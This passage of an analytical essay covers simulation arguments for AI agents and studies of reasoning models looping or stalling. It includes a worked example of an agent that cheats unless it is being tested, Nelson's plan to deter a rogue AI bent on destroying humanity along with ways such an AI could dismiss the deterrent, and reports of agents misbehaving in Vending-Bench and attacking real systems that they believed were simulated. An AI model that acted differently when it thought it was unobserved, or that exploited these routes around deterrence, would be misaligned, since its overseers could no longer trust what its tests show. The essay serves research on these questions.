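On Elga's account, Dr Evil can still act without knowing who he is, because he has a probability of being the duplicate and a clear reason to surrender. Weatherson's objection makes paralysis a more serious possibility. If Dr Evil can only say that his chance of being the duplicate is somewhere between 1% and 90%, and he would attack at 1% and surrender at 90%, his beliefs do not determine what he should do. He needs an additional rule, and a rule to avoid the worst possible outcome would make him surrender.

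Elga has a different worry, that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all with his experiences and all facing torture if they surrender. He would then probably be one of those brains and should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil with millions. The race would leave Dr Evil without a preference between surrendering and refusing only if the two threats balanced exactly.

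### Evidence gathered inside a simulation

Bostrom's argument relies on evidence about what computers can do. If we live in a simulation, that evidence comes from simulated laboratories, and the laws of physics outside may be different. The philosopher Jonathan Birch made this objection in *On the "Simulation Argument" and Selective Scepticism* (2013). He argued that Bostrom has to trust our evidence about the physical limits of computation while doubting our evidence about what we are made of.

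The physicist Sean Carroll calls a theory "cognitively unstable" if nobody living in a world where it is true could have good reason to believe it. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), he applied this to theories in which most observers are short-lived brains that form by chance, with false memories. Such a brain could not trust the physics that led it to the theory. Simulations are a less extreme case, because their designers may give the inhabitants accurate evidence.

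An agent that took the objection step by step might keep changing its mind. If the world is real, its evidence is good and points to a simulation. If the world is a simulation, its evidence is worthless and the agent should return to its initial view that the world is real. Suppose the evidence would make a simulation 99% likely if the agent could trust it, that the agent would otherwise fall back on 1%, and that it trusts the evidence only as far as it believes the world is real. If its current probability of a simulation is *p*, its next one is

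0.99(1 − p) + 0.01p = 0.99 − 0.98p.

Starting from zero, the agent moves to 0.99, then to about 0.02, then to 0.97. Its distance from 0.5 shrinks by only 2% each time, so it swings back and forth for a long time. But 0.5 is a fixed point, and the agent could find it immediately by solving the equation. An agent that uses ordinary probability theory would avoid this process. It would assign a probability to each complete hypothesis, which specifies how reliable the agent's evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and update once.

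Bostrom's defenders have two replies. The first is that civilisations that simulate their own past would copy their own physics, so the evidence inside would be roughly right about the computers outside. This helps with simulations of ancestors but not with those of invented worlds. The second is that confidence in a real world also undermines itself. Anyone who trusts the evidence because the world is real has to accept what it implies, which may be that most people like them are simulated. They can avoid this conclusion by doubting that civilisations survive long enough to run the simulations or want to run them, which Bostrom's argument allows.

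It can also be reasonable to trust only part of one's evidence. Elga assumes that Dr Evil knows people can duplicate minds but cannot invent memories from nothing. Dr Evil can then trust his memories about what happened to Dr Evil, while doubting that it happened to him. Birch accepts that selective scepticism may make sense in unusual circumstances, but denies that we are in them. His objection is a good reason not to be 99% sure of living in a simulation, but it does not reduce the probability to zero. Even a small probability may change what an agent should do.

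### When the answer changes the action

Suppose an act gains 1 if the world is real and loses L if it is a simulation, compared with doing nothing. If the probability of a simulation is *p*, the act is worth

(1 − p) − pL,

which is positive only if *p* is below 1/(1 + L).

| Loss if simulated (L) | The act pays if the probability of a simulation is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
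| 99 | 1% |

The agent doesn't need an exact value of *p*. If it thinks *p* is somewhere between 2% and 40%, it can go ahead when L is 1 and should refrain when L is 99. Thinking more about simulations is useful only for acts whose threshold lies within that range.

For most of an agent's decisions, the same act is best whether or not the agent is in a simulation. The warehouse agent's order earns money if the world is real and loses nothing if it is simulated. So, as with the possibility that nothing matters, the agent can drop the question unless it is certain of the answer. It would have to reconsider only if somebody gave it a specific reason to think that ordering pallets in a simulation would do harm.

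Dr Evil's case fits the same formula. With one duplicate, *p* is 50% on Elga's view, so he should surrender if he wants to avoid torture more than he wants to destroy the Earth. If he wants to avoid it 99 times as much, a 1% chance of being the duplicate is enough, so it hardly matters whether Elga or Weatherson is right about indifference.

### One policy for every copy

Some decision theorists recommend that the agent stop asking which copy it is. The real agent and its exact copies receive the same observations and run the same program, so they all do the same thing, and the agent can choose one policy for all of them. Turchin draws on one such theory, updateless decision theory, when he advises AIs that don't know how strong they are to cooperate as if each were choosing for all AIs in its position.

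Suppose there is one real agent and *n* simulated ones, and the agent cares equally about the results for each. The policy of acting gains 1 once and loses L in *n* places, for a total of

1 − nL.

It is worthwhile if *n* is below 1/L. An agent that instead considered itself equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 copies would have *p* = *n*/(*n* + 1), which is below 1/(1 + L) under exactly the same condition.

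The policy method removes the question "Which one am I?", but the agent must still decide how many copies there are and how much weight to give each. The weights also depend on its goal. An agent that only wants real crates on real shelves can give simulated warehouses a weight of zero, while one that wants to avoid pain may care as much about a simulated victim as a real one.

The methods lead to different choices if a copy's behaviour affects what happens to the real agent. Suppose a developer tests an agent in a simulation and releases it only if it behaves well. In the real world, cheating is worth 1 to the agent and honesty 0.6. In the simulation, the agent loses nothing by either choice. An agent that considers only its own position cheats, because cheating gains 0.4 if the world is real and loses nothing if it is simulated. But then it also cheats in the test, and the developer never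 releases it. An agent that chooses one policy for both situations takes this into account. If the probability that such a test takes place is *t*, cheating is worth 1 − *t* on average, so honesty is better when *t* is above 0.4. This agent has to estimate the chance that the developer runs a test, which is an ordinary empirical question, rather than the chance that it is in one.

### Threatening a rogue AI with simulation

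Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007 that humanity could protect itself from a rogue AI by making it doubt whether it is in a simulation. In his example, the AI wants to calculate a number to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware. Nelson publicly promised that if people build a friendly AI instead, he will ask it to simulate the rogue AI that might have arisen, with the same beliefs, goals and observations. If the simulated AI tries to destroy humanity, he will shut it down before it finishes its calculation. If it changes its plans and becomes friendly, he will let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read this promise could not be sure it was not the simulated one.

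The threat could work even if the AI considers a simulation unlikely. Suppose finishing the calculation is worth 1 to the AI, and the speedup from destroying humanity is worth another 0.01. Attacking would then gain 0.01 in the real world and lose 1 in a simulation, so it has a positive expected value only if the probability of a simulation is below 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. In Turchin's version, the AI would give up even less, since it would have to spend only a millionth of its resources on looking after people.

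But the AI may not consider a simulation even that likely. Elga's principle does not apply here, because it covers only duplicates within the same possible world. Nelson's simulated AI exists only in a future where people succeed in building a friendly AI, while the real one exists in a future where they fail. Elga rejects as absurd the stronger principle that positions in different possible worlds are equally likely just because they feel the same. So the rogue AI has to estimate how likely each future is. Turchin points out that it may not believe that anyone will build a friendly AI, that Nelson will have access to that AI, or that the friendly AI will be able to model the rogue one.

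Suppose the two futures are equally likely, and in the good one there is a 2% chance that Nelson keeps his promise by running a single accurate copy. On average there are then 0.5 real rogue AIs and 0.01 simulated ones, so the probability of being in a simulation is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%, which is just enough to deter the AI. Running a hundred copies would raise this probability to about 67% if the AI counts the expected number of copies, but would not change it if the AI considers only which future it is in.

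Nelson's blog, in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), and the post before it, compares the plan with Elga's and lists six ways it could fail:

- The AI destroys the world before it thinks about simulations.
- Its way of reasoning leads it to reject the idea.
- Its makers build in the assumption that its world is real.
- It evolves, and the assumption that its world is real proves useful enough to become fixed.
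- It creates many simulated copies of itself.
- Its goal refers only to things outside any simulation, or includes a refusal to give in to rewards and punishments.

The fifth would work much like Dr Evil's brains in vats. Nelson calls the AI irrational in the first four cases, because AIs in its position would on average achieve more of their goals by taking the possibility of a simulation seriously. This is an argument about policies, and an AI could respond by committing to a different policy, that of ignoring all such threats, before it learned of any. Simulating and punishing it would then achieve nothing, and a friendly AI might see no point in doing so. This response fails if Nelson's side keeps the promise regardless.

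Nelson thinks the plan has a small but not negligible chance of success. The promise is easy to make, but an AI's doubt about whether it is simulated may have side effects. Turchin warns that an AI which concludes that it is in a simulation may stop serving its real makers and try to please imaginary ones, whose goals may be bad. That AI would act on a false belief without hesitation. An AI that reacted as Nelson hopes would also carry on with its calculation, but harmlessly. How language models behave when they suspect they are in a simulation is a separate, empirical question.

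### Simulations inside simulations

In the later version of his message, Turchin claims that most simulations are inside other simulations, and that an AI cannot know how many levels there are. This uncertainty can make an agent's calculations break down.

Suppose that at each level there is a probability *q* of another level above it, and that the stakes multiply by *r* with each step up, perhaps because the owners there control more resources. If the stakes at the agent's own level are 1, the next level contributes *qr* to the expected total, the one above that (*qr*)², and so on:

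1 + qr + (qr)² + (qr)³ + … = 1 / (1 − qr).

The total is finite only if *qr* is below 1. With *q* = 0.5, the agent expects just one level above its own on average, but the results can be very different:

| Levels included | r = 1.5 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 3.77 | 113 |
| 20 | 3.99 | 6,649 |
| All | 4 | Infinite |

When *r* is 3, each level is half as likely as the one below it but matters three times as much, so the highest level the agent has considered always dominates its estimate. Two acts with infinite expected totals are then hard to compare, as infinite values generally are.

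The agent's answer can also keep changing. Suppose the owners at every second level want act A and the others want act B. With *r* = 3, A's lead over B is 1 after one level, −0.5 after two, 1.75 after three and −1.63 after four. The agent's preference switches with each level it considers, and the lead changes by more each time. With *r* = 1.5, the lead is 1, then 0.25, then 0.81, and it approaches 0.57. A always stays ahead, so the agent can stop at any level and choose the same act.

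Limiting utility fixes this. If the stakes at each level are capped at 100, then with *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 3 they rise to 81 at the fifth level and stay at 100 from the sixth. Further levels become less likely but no more important, so the total is finite, at about 19.4. The agent can compare its options again and ignore very high levels.

About 18.4 of that total still comes from levels above the agent's own, so its choices would depend mainly on what it imagines the simulation's owners want, which it has almost no evidence about. A limit of 10 would reduce the total to 7.25, and a limit of a million would raise it to about 631. The designer's choice of limit therefore prevents paralysis but also determines how far speculation about higher levels can outweigh the agent's work. If the agent has no more reason to think that the owners want one act than another, their possible wishes cancel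 out and it can decide by the stakes at its own level. Turchin argues that they do not cancel out when the act is killing humanity, because an AI can later reverse a decision to spare people but cannot undo killing them.

### Universes that simulate themselves

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) shows that mathematics alone does not limit the number of levels of simulation. One might still expect physics to limit it, because a computer inside a universe seems necessarily weaker than the universe itself. Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its surroundings, and treats time as a series of steps. For one universe to simulate another, its computer must be able to work out the other's complete state at any chosen time and then stop.

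He proves that this is possible if a program can calculate how the simulated universe develops and the simulating universe contains a computer that can run any program and has as much memory as it needs. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), this means that deeper levels need not be weaker than those above them and infinite chains of simulations are consistent.

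Under slightly stronger conditions, a universe can simulate itself. For any chosen time, some program can calculate the state of the whole universe at that time, including the computer running it. Wolpert's proof relies on Kleene's theorem, which allows a program to use its own text.

This is consistent with the earlier result that an agent which simulates itself up to its present decision never decides, because Wolpert also proves that the computer always finishes later than the time it is simulating. If it finished by then, its memory at that moment would have to hold a description of the whole universe, made up of the surroundings and that same memory, so the description would have to be longer than itself. In one of Wolpert's examples, a computer stores the initial state of its surroundings, does nothing but count until the chosen time arrives, and then calculates what the surroundings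 were like at that time. Together with its record of its own state, this gives the state of the whole universe at a moment that has already passed, so an agent could not use such a simulation to find out what it is about to do.

Wolpert argues that if we ran such a program, there would be two versions of us, we could not determine by experiment which one we were, and it would be meaningless to ask which was real. This goes further than the theorem, which requires only that the computer output a correct description. Whether the calculation also produces another person is a philosophical question.

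Two universes that both meet Wolpert's conditions can also simulate each other. An agent in such a pair might find no top level. If it counted every trip around the loop as another level, *q* would be 1, and the total would be infinite unless the stakes shrank with each level. If it accepted Wolpert's view that all the copies are the same person, it could choose one policy and count the loop once.

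Wolpert also shows that no algorithm can decide, for every universe, whether that universe can simulate itself. He infers that we can never rule out being in a universe that simulates itself accurately up to some future time and then splits into two versions. This inference is too strong because it may still be possible to settle particular cases, as it is with the halting problem.

He also shows that nobody can give the same probability to every universe that a program could calculate. There are infinitely many, and they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so equal probabilities would add up to zero or infinity instead of one. This rules out indifference among all possible universes, but it doesn't affect Elga's principle for two duplicates in the same world. An agent can instead give simpler universes more weight, as AIXI does.

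Wolpert considers a simulation that runs in encrypted form, so that its owners need a key to read the results. If the owners lost the key, the inhabitants would notice nothing, but the owners could not in practice find out what the inhabitants had done and so would have no basis for rewarding or punishing them. An agent that took this possibility seriously would have no reason to behave differently because of it.

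## Language models that loop or stall

Unlike the agents in the previous sections, which follow decision rules that somebody wrote, language models learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Some of them get stuck. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Experiments and records of failed runs can show what makes such a model loop.

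### How a loop starts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it reads the text so far, gives every possible next token a probability, picks one and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token.

If a model at temperature zero read only the last thousand tokens, it would loop forever once it had written the same thousand tokens twice, as a machine with finitely many states does. Most models read much more than that, and the text keeps growing, so they never get exactly the same input twice, but they still loop.

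In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same passage of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times. At temperature zero, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers and one with 32 billion in 37%. Harder problems caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

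OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on text written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. It looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop no more often than the original, so Pipis and colleagues looked for the cause in what the smaller model had failed to learn.

They reproduced the effect in a small maze. Each walk begins at a start point and moves to a hub with five paths, one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walk moved from the hub towards the goal 70% of the time and jumped back to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the five paths apart divides the 70% equally among them, 14% each. Jumping back is easy to learn, so the model still gives it the full 30%, and at temperature zero it jumps back whenever it reaches the hub. Their model reached the goal in only 5.5% of its walks, although picking a path at random would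 have succeeded 20% of the time.

In a chain of thought, restating a known fact corresponds to jumping back. On an AIME problem about twelve letters arranged in pairs, OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then wrote over and over that each word is a pair in alphabetical order. When Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the text from just before the final loop, it continued the solution without getting stuck, including at temperature zero.

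A loop can also begin when no step is hard. In a second version of the maze, the training walks chose among the five paths at random and went back to the start after a wrong choice. The trained model gave each path close to the correct 20% probability, but its small errors made the same paths slightly more likely on every visit. At temperature zero, it took its most frequent path about 12 times per walk and reached the goal in 44% of walks. A little randomness raised the success rate to about 99%.

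### Why repetition feeds itself

Once a passage has appeared several times, the repetition is evidence that it will appear again. Pipis and colleagues added a few walks to the training data, about one in a thousand, that go back and forth between the start and the hub. This barely changed how the model began a walk. But after it had gone back several times, the probability that it would do so again rose towards 1.

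*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a matching pattern inside two reasoning models. When these models choose a token, they give most weight to the very beginning and the most recent part of the text. During a loop, the recent part consists of repetitions, which make another repetition more likely.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of leaving a loop at its first opportunity. If the chance stays at 70% each round, the model is practically certain to leave within a few rounds. If each repetition halves the chance, to 35%, then 17.5% and so on, about 13% of runs never leave the loop.

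Raising the temperature makes loops rarer but doesn't correct what the model learned wrongly. In a version of the maze where the training walks also included some wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

Every commercial system also limits the number of tokens in an answer, so no loop goes on forever. But a model that reaches the limit during a loop has often not given an answer. Duan and colleagues tried a gentler method, inserting an instruction to conclude and answer when a loop began. Depending on the model, 58% to 80% of the numerical loops ended within the next 4,000 tokens. They counted a case as a success if the model finished its chain of thought, whether or not the answer was right.

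### What kinds of task cause loops

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems in seven groups of 100. Three groups consist of long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of digits. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, path planning, deduction puzzles, and puzzles about circles of people who make statements about whether others in the circle are lying. They told the models not to skip any step, and compared loop rates on these problems with those on the AIME and on 200 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA.

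| Model | AIME 2025 | SuperGPQA | LoopBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 7.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 1.0% | 30.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0% | 0.5% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% |

The table counts loops of repeated digits and repeated sentences together. For the two commercial models, nearly all the loops were of digits, and each model repeated sentences in only about 2 of the 700 problems.

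Some of the digit loops may not be failures. Duan and colleagues count more than 500 tokens of repeated digits as a loop, but in one sample problem the model must compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. Duan and colleagues also conclude that a model's size makes no clear difference to how often it loops, although in their results the rate falls with size across the three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (62%, 56% and 50%, from smallest to largest).

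The sentence loops are closer to what Turchin had in mind. They usually begin at an impasse, where the model has found no solution but does not stop. Words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" become more frequent, and the sentences return to the same few ideas before they repeat word for word. Duan and colleagues used this change to predict loops. Their detector caught 64% to 76% of the loops, usually about 40 sentences early, but raised a false alarm in 24% to 34% of normal runs.

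A model about to loop often writes about its own failure to make progress. In these cases, a calculation or a puzzle caused the impasse, and the self-doubt came afterward. An observer who saw only the end of such a run might mistake the self-doubt for the cause.

In LoopBench, only the circles of truth-tellers and liars involve circular reference. The published loop rates combine all seven groups of problems, so they don't show whether circular problems cause more loops than the Tower of Hanoi.

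### Questions with a missing premise

Most of Turchin's landmines are questions that nobody can answer with the available information. A school problem with a number left out is a simple example of an unanswerable question. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave such problems to seven reasoning models and five ordinary ones. They removed a necessary premise from 582 problems in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic, and from 58 harder problems, and used the complete versions as controls. They also wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables and paired the stories of 300 simple problems with questions that didn't match, but these two sets have no controls.

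The table gives the average length, in tokens, of answers to the GSM8K problems, and how often the model declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

| Model | Complete problem | Premise removed | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
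| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when the problem had no solution. GPT-4o wrote slightly less. (The control lengths for two other models, S1.1-32B and QwQ-32B, are identical on both sets of problems, which is probably a copying error.)

The reasoning models usually found the fault. In 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to these problems, the chain of thought mentioned that the problem might have no solution, on average in the second step. The model then reread the question, guessed what the user meant and started again. When asked for the value of *a* with no other information, it wrote for several minutes and answered 2.

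This is the closest experimental parallel to an agent stuck on an unanswerable question, but the question is not at all philosophical, and most of these runs ended in a confident wrong answer instead of an endless loop.

Fan and colleagues suspect that training rewards correct answers without penalising length enough. They also found that an ordinary Qwen model wrote longer answers to everything and declined unsolvable problems less often after they trained it on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's answers to unsolvable formulas.

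*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares ordinary and reasoning versions of the same model and attributes the longer, worse answers on unanswerable questions to the reasoning training. It also offers a remedy, which is to reward the model during training for stopping soon after its chain of thought has identified the missing information. If training can both create and reduce the problem, unanswerable questions do not inevitably cause it.

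Reasoning models also write too much about questions that have answers. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tests five models on five sets of problems, asking for a trial answer at every step. On average, 41% to 52% of the tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one. Some of this text may be useful checking, but continuing can also reduce accuracy. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports accuracy losses from overthinking of 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points across six models, with 16 runs per question.

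The models lost the most, about 17 points, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On mathematics problems they produced even more surplus text but lost less than 2 points, so the length of a chain of thought is a poor measure of the loss.

### Statements that depend on one another

An undefined variable leaves a question open because information is missing. A circular question can contain all the information needed and still defeat a reader who works through it one reference at a time. Suppose that:

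- A's statement is that B's is true.
- B's statement is that C's is false.
- C's statement is that A's is false and B's is true.

Whether A's statement is true depends on B's, which depends on C's, which depends on A's again, so we could follow the chain forever. But we can instead try all eight combinations of true and false. The only consistent one makes A's and B's statements true and C's false.

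In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) used 56 circular systems of this kind, each with exactly one solution. For each system, he made a control with almost the same wording and the same correct answer, but removed the circle by replacing some of the references with their values in the solution. He gave both versions to four open models, which could answer "true", "false", "undetermined" or "inconsistent".

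The models answered 72% of the controls correctly but only 32% of the circular systems. They called the circular systems inconsistent 31 percentage points more often, although every system had a solution. When Bae rewrote the circular systems as lists of conditions that did not mention truth, the models got only 18% right but called them inconsistent much less often, so difficulty alone does not explain the errors. He concludes that the models treat a circle they can't resolve as a contradiction.

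That is a confident wrong answer. Only 4% of responses reached the 4,096-token limit, and most of those came from one model that writes at length. Bae also looked inside the models for signs that their internal assessment of the circular questions kept changing, and his main test found none. The experiment has good controls, but none of the four models is a specialised reasoning model, which would be more likely to loop. The main test also covers only statements about other statements, not questions about the model itself.

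*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) includes an experiment with 50 paradoxical tasks, such as finding a married bachelor without redefining either word. Each prompt ends with a request to reflect on any sense of internal conflict. The experiment measures how often the models describe inner experiences, not how long they write or whether they get stuck.

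### Asking a model to improve its own answer

An agent that keeps examining its own reasoning reads text it has already written. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, studied how this affects the answers of three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. He ran 144 sequences of ten rounds. In each round, the model received its previous answer and an instruction to improve it. In half of the sequences, the third round included one outside check, such as a calculation or a verified fact.

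His main measure was the edit distance between successive answers, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Without the outside check, the distance fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. It fell by 84% for Claude 3 Haiku, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the check, it rose from 0.148 in the second round to 0.190 in the fourth.

The answers changed less from round to round, but accuracy on the arithmetic and programming tasks stayed the same or fell slightly. DeVilling therefore argues that the models were settling on their answers whether or not they were right, and not because the answers no longer needed improvement. Settling in this way is the opposite of instability. The models kept rewording a fixed answer, and by his own criterion only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences ever stopped changing.

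The study has only six sequences for each combination of model, task and condition. It also lacks a control in which the third round contains something new but useless. Any new text might make the next answer change more, so the rebound does not prove that outside information corrects errors. The "reflection" tasks, one of four groups, could have been the most relevant here, but DeVilling does not report their results separately.

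In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review experiments in which models revise their own answers without outside feedback. The answers usually stop improving after a few rounds and often get worse. They find no evidence that current models have the complete access to their own workings that their formal theory of self-improvement requires. A model that writes about its own reasoning is therefore describing something it has only partial access to.

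### Agents left without a task

If questions about the self could stall a model, it would be easiest to see in an agent with nothing else to do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, telling each agent that it had no task and could do what it wanted. The agent could store notes and message a human operator. Each run lasted ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the program restarted the agent with its own last message.

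In 7 of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 designed an algorithm based on ant trails, wrote a program for it and checked the code for mistakes. In 4 runs the agent experimented on itself, and in the other 7 it wrote mainly about its own nature. The behavior depended strongly on the model. GPT-5 and o3 produced projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote mainly about its own nature in all three of its runs.

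Szeider reports no run that stopped or got caught in a loop. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 began with the paradox of whether a ship remains the same ship after all its planks are replaced. It went on to Gödel's theorems, theories of consciousness, chaos theory and the fact that its conversation with the operator would end. The program warned an agent when its notes became too similar from one cycle to the next, and Szeider writes that this rarely happened in ten cycles.

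The self-prediction problem occurred in practice in one run of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but when the cycle began, it read its notes instead. It concluded that it could not predict single actions and next predicted only a broad category, rather than continuing to correct the forecast. This is much like replacing an exact simulation of oneself with a rough summary.

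Eleven of the 18 runs therefore dealt with the agent itself, and none of them stalled. This counts against the idea that merely considering such questions is dangerous. But each run lasted only ten cycles, each model had only three runs, and the program restarted the agent after each cycle whatever it had written. The instructions also told the agent that it existed in cycles, which invites thoughts about its nature. Most importantly, none of the agents had a task, so Szeider's study cannot show whether the same thoughts would have kept an agent from working.

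### Stalls in long runs

Agents given a job sometimes break down. In Vending-Bench, a simulation that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025, a model runs a vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee, over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model they tested had some runs that went wrong, and a few of these ended in loops from which the model rarely recovered. The breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's memory for text filling up.

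In the best-known run, the failure began when Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived before it had. It could not stock the machine and decided to close the business, which the simulation does not allow. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI, and its text became stranger as the run went on.

A similar case occurred in AI Village, a project in which several models work in public on their own computers. Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed its own mistakes in using the computer to software faults, gave up on parts of its work and published a plea for help.

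In August 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted screenshots in which the model failed to fix a program and then wrote many times in a row that it was a disgrace. Logan Kilpatrick, who manages AI products at Google, called this an infinite looping bug that the company was working to fix. The repeated sentences were about the model itself, but they began after it failed at an ordinary programming task.

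Anthropic describes a loop with a clearer cause in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026. During training, the model sometimes worked out one answer to a problem, wrote down another, noted the mistake and then made it again. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". In its example, the correct answer was 24, but an error in the training data meant that 48 was rewarded. The chain of thought switched between the two answers and at one point included a claim that a demon was responsible. Of all these records, this is the closest to instability as defined earlier.

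People select and share the strangest runs, so these cases are poor evidence of how often breakdowns happen. In each one, though, an ordinary error or obstacle came before the model's remarks about itself or the end of the business. Models that decided their surroundings were simulated raise a different problem, because they mostly kept acting.

### Rules for stopping

A system can calculate whether another step of thought is worth its cost, but it might also check whether its conclusions have stopped changing. Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, propose a test of this kind. They describe the system's current understanding as a state θ, which records claims, the evidence for them, conflicts and open questions. An operation P adds a piece of evidence to the state. An operation Q tidies up what is already there, for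 example by resolving a conflict. The test compares the two possible orders:

Ω = ‖Q(P(θ)) − P(Q(θ))‖.

Here ‖ ‖ is the distance between the two resulting states. If it makes a difference whether the system tidies up before or after it reads the next piece of evidence, Ω is large and the system should continue. The system stops when the average of Ω over the last few steps falls below a chosen threshold.

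The difference can also be zero when the system hasn't settled. Suppose the state is a single number, P triples it and Q halves it. Both orders multiply the number by 1.5, so Ω is zero however far the number is from settling. Guha and colleagues prove conditions that rule this out, at least close to the state that Q no longer changes. Their proof assumes that new evidence doesn't change that state either. They also note that a small Ω does not mean that the answer is correct.

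The rule would handle many philosophical landmines. If no evidence bears on a question, P leaves the state unchanged, applying P and Q in either order gives Q(θ), and Ω is zero. The system would stop after looking at a few useless pieces of evidence, though it would still need a default action. The rule works less well if the system counts its own speculation as evidence, because each new thought might then change the state again.

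Guha and colleagues illustrate the rule with a two-dimensional worked example, not with a language model. To apply it to a model that keeps its reasoning as plain text, someone would first have to build the state and both operations. Existing systems mostly use a fixed limit on tokens or steps.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares how often models loop on questions about themselves, their goals or reality with how often they loop on other unanswerable questions. Fan and colleagues measure response length on unanswerable questions, but only arithmetic ones. Bae tests circular questions with good controls but measures wrong verdicts rather than looping. Szeider's agents thought about themselves, but they had no task and the study had no comparison group.

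The evidence shows that a difficult sum, a missing number or a wrong label in the training data is enough to cause a loop or pages of useless text, without any question about the self. It is still unclear whether such a question makes loops more likely. Models are trained on a great deal of philosophy in which the writer discusses a question for a few pages and then stops, which might make loops less likely than on an unsolvable sum. But a question about the model's own goal has no obvious point at which to say that information is missing, which might make them more likely.

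An experiment could settle this by changing two things separately: whom a question is about, and whether it has an answer. In a warehouse task, for instance, the four versions might be:

| | About the agent itself | About another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Has an answer | Which of your instructions sets the order limit? | Which of its instructions sets the order limit? |
| Has no answer | What ultimately justifies your goal? | What ultimately justifies its goal? |

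If the problem is only that the questions are unanswerable, the two columns should give the same results. If self-reference adds to the problem, the lower left cell should differ from the lower right by more than the two upper cells differ from each other. Similar sets of questions could cover the agent's world-model and whether it is simulated, with missing-premise problems of the same length as a further control.

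The agent should have real work to do at the same time, such as an order that is due. The experimenters could then separately record whether the run reached its token limit, whether it ended without an order, and how often the agent's preferred order changed when they asked for a trial answer at regular intervals. They should also check whether the order was good, since an agent that confidently placed a bad order would pass the other three tests.

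The experiment would have to be large. If 5% of runs loop on ordinary unanswerable questions and 10% on questions about the self, about 430 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For a model that repeats sentences in 0.3% of its answers, about the rate of the best models on LoopBench, detecting a doubling would take about 7,800 runs of each kind. The runs would also need many different questions, because repeated answers to the same question tend to fail in the same way.

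## Agents that took the real world for a simulation

In 2026, AI companies and a British government institute tested how well language models could break into computers. During these tests, several models attacked real systems on the internet, and some of them wrote repeatedly that these systems were simulated.

### Why models have reason to wonder

Unlike most people, language models regularly encounter convincing fake worlds. Developers train models on mock websites and invented companies, and test them in similar settings before release. A common security test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model gets a fictional story, a target machine and the task of retrieving a secret piece of data, the "flag". A model that suspects it is in a simulation during such an exercise is usually right.

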